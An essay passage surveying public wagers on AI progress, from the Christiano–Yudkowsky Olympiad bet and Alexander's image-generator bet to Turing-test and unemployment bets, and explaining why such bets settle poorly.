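The AI safety researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether AI progress would be smooth or sudden, though neither was a skeptic in this debate. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and recorded Yudkowsky's estimate as at least 16%. They bet no money. By Christiano's reckoning, someone who had trusted them equally should trust Yudkowsky twice as much as Christiano if AI won gold, and Christiano about 1.1 times as much as Yudkowsky if it did not.

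AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025, and Christiano confirmed that he had lost the bet, though the winner had also thought this unlikely. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five problems the systems solved were no harder than ones AI could already do, while the sixth was far harder than anything AI had solved before. The same systems could have earned a different medal on a slightly different set of problems.

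Scott Alexander and a commenter called Vitor bet on the progress of AI image generators. In 2022, these often mixed up the parts of a scene, for example by putting lipstick on an astronaut instead of on the fox he was holding. Vitor thought that fixing this would take something close to general intelligence. They agreed on five prompts and a stake of $100, as Alexander recounts in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*. Alexander would win if, by June 2025, a model got at least three of the prompts right, with ten attempts at each.

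Three months later Alexander declared victory, but graders at Surge AI, a data-labelling company, found that the model had got only one prompt right. In January 2024 they found that newer models got two right. GPT-4o got all five right in 2025, and the agreed judge, the writer Gwern, ruled for Alexander.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus accepts that Alexander won but denies that AI had mastered the underlying skill. The prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them. When he asked the same model for an image of a stage with a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and three other odd figures, it failed all four times. Alexander reports a similar failure on a harder prompt of his own. The rules were also lenient. A model that gets one image in ten right has a 65% chance of at least one success in ten attempts, which gives it a 77% chance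 of winning the bet.

The economist Bryan Caplan made a bet that guards better against this problem. In January 2023, he wrote in *AI Bet!* that ChatGPT had earned a D on his labour economics midterm, and that new technologies overpromise at least 95% of the time. He bet Barnett $500 at even odds that by January 2029 no AI would get an A on five of his six most recent midterms. Caplan grades the exams himself, but Barnett can appeal to another economist.

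By then Barnett had changed his mind about the pace of progress, so he was betting on the opposite side from the year before. Two months later GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100 on the same exam, comfortably an A. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote, "Base rates have clearly failed me." He suspected that the model had seen his earlier post, but it also got an A on a new midterm (*GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A*).

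Caplan did not concede, because he still gave himself a 10–15% chance of winning by luck. That estimate is reasonable, since a system that earns an A on 90% of exams has about an 11% chance of earning fewer than five As on six exams.

### Bets on general intelligence and the economy

The oldest of these bets is between the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor, with $20,000 at stake. Kurzweil says a computer will pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. Under the rules in Kurzweil (2002), *A wager on the Turing test*, three judges each chat by text for two hours with the computer and two hours with each of three people. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank all four by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must match or beat that of at least two of the people.

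This is much stricter than the usual Turing test. According to a comment on the prediction-market page *AGI When?*, people took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, but the conversations lasted only five minutes. The ranking rule is also flawed, because if the judges could not tell the computer from a person, they would rank it at random, and it would fail this part about 44% of the time.

The result may matter less than the two men expected, whoever wins. *Beyond the Turing Test* (2026), from CHIA, a research centre at the University of Cambridge, says the Turing test was largely abandoned as a formal benchmark years ago.

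Marcus has twice failed to get Elon Musk to accept a bet. In 2022, Musk said that AGI would probably arrive by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet him $100,000. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, report that other people raised the pool to $500,000. Musk would have won if AI could do three of five tasks. The later bet with Brundage reused four of the tasks, and the fifth was cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen. In 2024, Musk guessed that AI would be smarter than any one person by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus relayed an investor's offer to raise the stakes to $10 million.

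Musk took neither bet. He would almost certainly have lost the one for 2025, when the best agents could reliably do only half-hour tasks. Marcus might well have lost money on the 2022 offer, since its tasks involving film, novels, code and proofs all look more achievable now than they did then. Musk's silence is weak evidence of what he believes, because even the larger sum is trivial to him.

Others have tried to bet on the economy. In February 2026 the writer Freddie deBoer offered to bet Alexander $5,000 that it would remain "normal" through February 2029. According to the forum user zeshen, deBoer's conditions include unemployment of no more than 18%, total output no more than 35% above its 2026 level, and productivity growth of no more than 20% over three years. Kling's *AI and the Economy* quotes deBoer as saying he used official statistics because people can keep redefining a term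 like AGI.

These limits are very generous to deBoer. Electrification raised productivity in American factories by about 5.8% a year in the 1920s. A surge that fast across the entire economy would raise productivity by about 18% in three years and still not lose him the bet, although the two figures measure productivity in slightly different ways. But the terms are also harsh, because he has to be right about every condition. zeshen would take his side on all of them except the condition that no occupational category loses half its jobs, because some categories are so small that this could happen anyway.

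David Manheim accepted a narrower bet from Vasco Grilo, who regards AI as a normal technology. In *I bet superforecaster David Manheim 2 k$ that the unemployment rate*, Grilo stakes $2,000 against Manheim's $1,000 that American unemployment in 2027 will not exceed 8%.

The table sorts the bets by the claim that each mainly tests. Nobody bets on the descriptive claim, since it concerns the past.

| Bet or offer | Main claim | Result so far |
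|---|---|---|
| Barnett and Besiroglu, seven milestones | Continuation | Both conceded in 2023 |
| Christiano and Yudkowsky, Olympiad gold | Continuation | Yudkowsky won in 2025 |
| Alexander and Vitor, images | Continuation | Alexander won in 2025 |
| Caplan and Barnett, economics exams | Continuation | Open, with Barnett well ahead |
| Grilo and Manheim, unemployment | Transfer | Open until the end of 2027 |
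| deBoer's offer to Alexander | Transfer | Would run until February 2029 |
| Marcus and Brundage, ten tasks | Generality | Open until the end of 2027 |
| Kapor and Kurzweil, Turing test | Generality | Open until the end of 2029 |
| Marcus's offers to Musk | Generality | Musk did not accept |

The side that expected faster progress has won or is winning all four bets on test results. None of the bets on practical use has finished, so they can't yet show whether skeptics do better there. The timing also favours proponents, as it does with the researchers' forecasts, because proponents can win as soon as AI passes a test, while skeptics have to wait for the deadline.

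### Why bets settle less than hoped

Bets about AI ability depend heavily on the judges. Alexander counted three correct images where Surge AI's graders counted one. Metaculus forecasters gave a 90% chance that the graders would declare him the winner for 2023, but the graders did not declare him the winner. People can easily misjudge how a judge will rule on whether a screenplay is good enough for an Oscar, since they can misjudge a ruling on whether a llama has a bell on its tail.

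Official statistics remove most of this discretion, but many things besides AI affect them. If investors lost faith in AI companies and the stock market crashed, pushing unemployment above 8% in 2027, Manheim would win his bet with Grilo because AI had fallen short of expectations.

The bettors are also not a representative sample of either side. Marcus stayed out of the image bet because he thought it was stupid, so Alexander's win counts against Vitor's prediction, not Marcus's. Some people avoid betting altogether. After losing a bet on unemployment to Caplan, the economist Tyler Cowen complained that the end of a bet becomes about the two people's relative status. Those who do bet may not have thought very hard. Barnett had not read the MATH problems, and Christiano described his bet as mostly a test of his intuition about a field he had never worked in.

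Money causes a deeper problem, because it may be worth much less in the future that one side expects. If AI kills everyone, winnings are worthless, and if it makes everyone rich, they hardly matter. Suppose a dollar would be worth only a fraction v of its normal value in a world with AGI. Someone who bets on AGI then breaks even at

own stake ÷ (own stake + v × other side's stake).

With equal stakes and v at one tenth, the break-even probability is 91%. Someone who is 80% sure that AGI is coming should therefore refuse an even bet on it, and refusing would not be hypocritical.

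Long bets are even less attractive because the stake could earn interest elsewhere. The taker of Barnett and Besiroglu's 2030 bet stood to gain $500 on a $1,500 stake, a 33% return over almost eight years, or less than 4% a year. One commenter noted that index funds would probably return more. Hardly anyone had a financial reason to accept, so the small number of takers was weak evidence that people with short timelines did not believe what they said. Barnett and Besiroglu offered to use a series of two-year contracts to avoid locking up money.

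In *Another End-of-the-World Bet*, Caplan pays Greg Colbourn $250 up front, and Colbourn repays $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world still exists in 2030. Caplan made a similar bet with Yudkowsky in 2017. Ignoring interest, Colbourn expects to break even if he thinks the world has a 50% chance of ending by 2030. But someone who expects the world to end can also borrow from a bank, often on better terms, so even a pessimist might reasonably turn Caplan down.

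Christiano avoided most of these difficulties by stating beforehand what he would conclude from a loss. He wrote that an Olympiad gold might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to about 40%. Such a statement requires no money or opponent, and it works even if money becomes worthless. It also shows readers how much the bettor thinks the result should matter, which the size of a stake does not.
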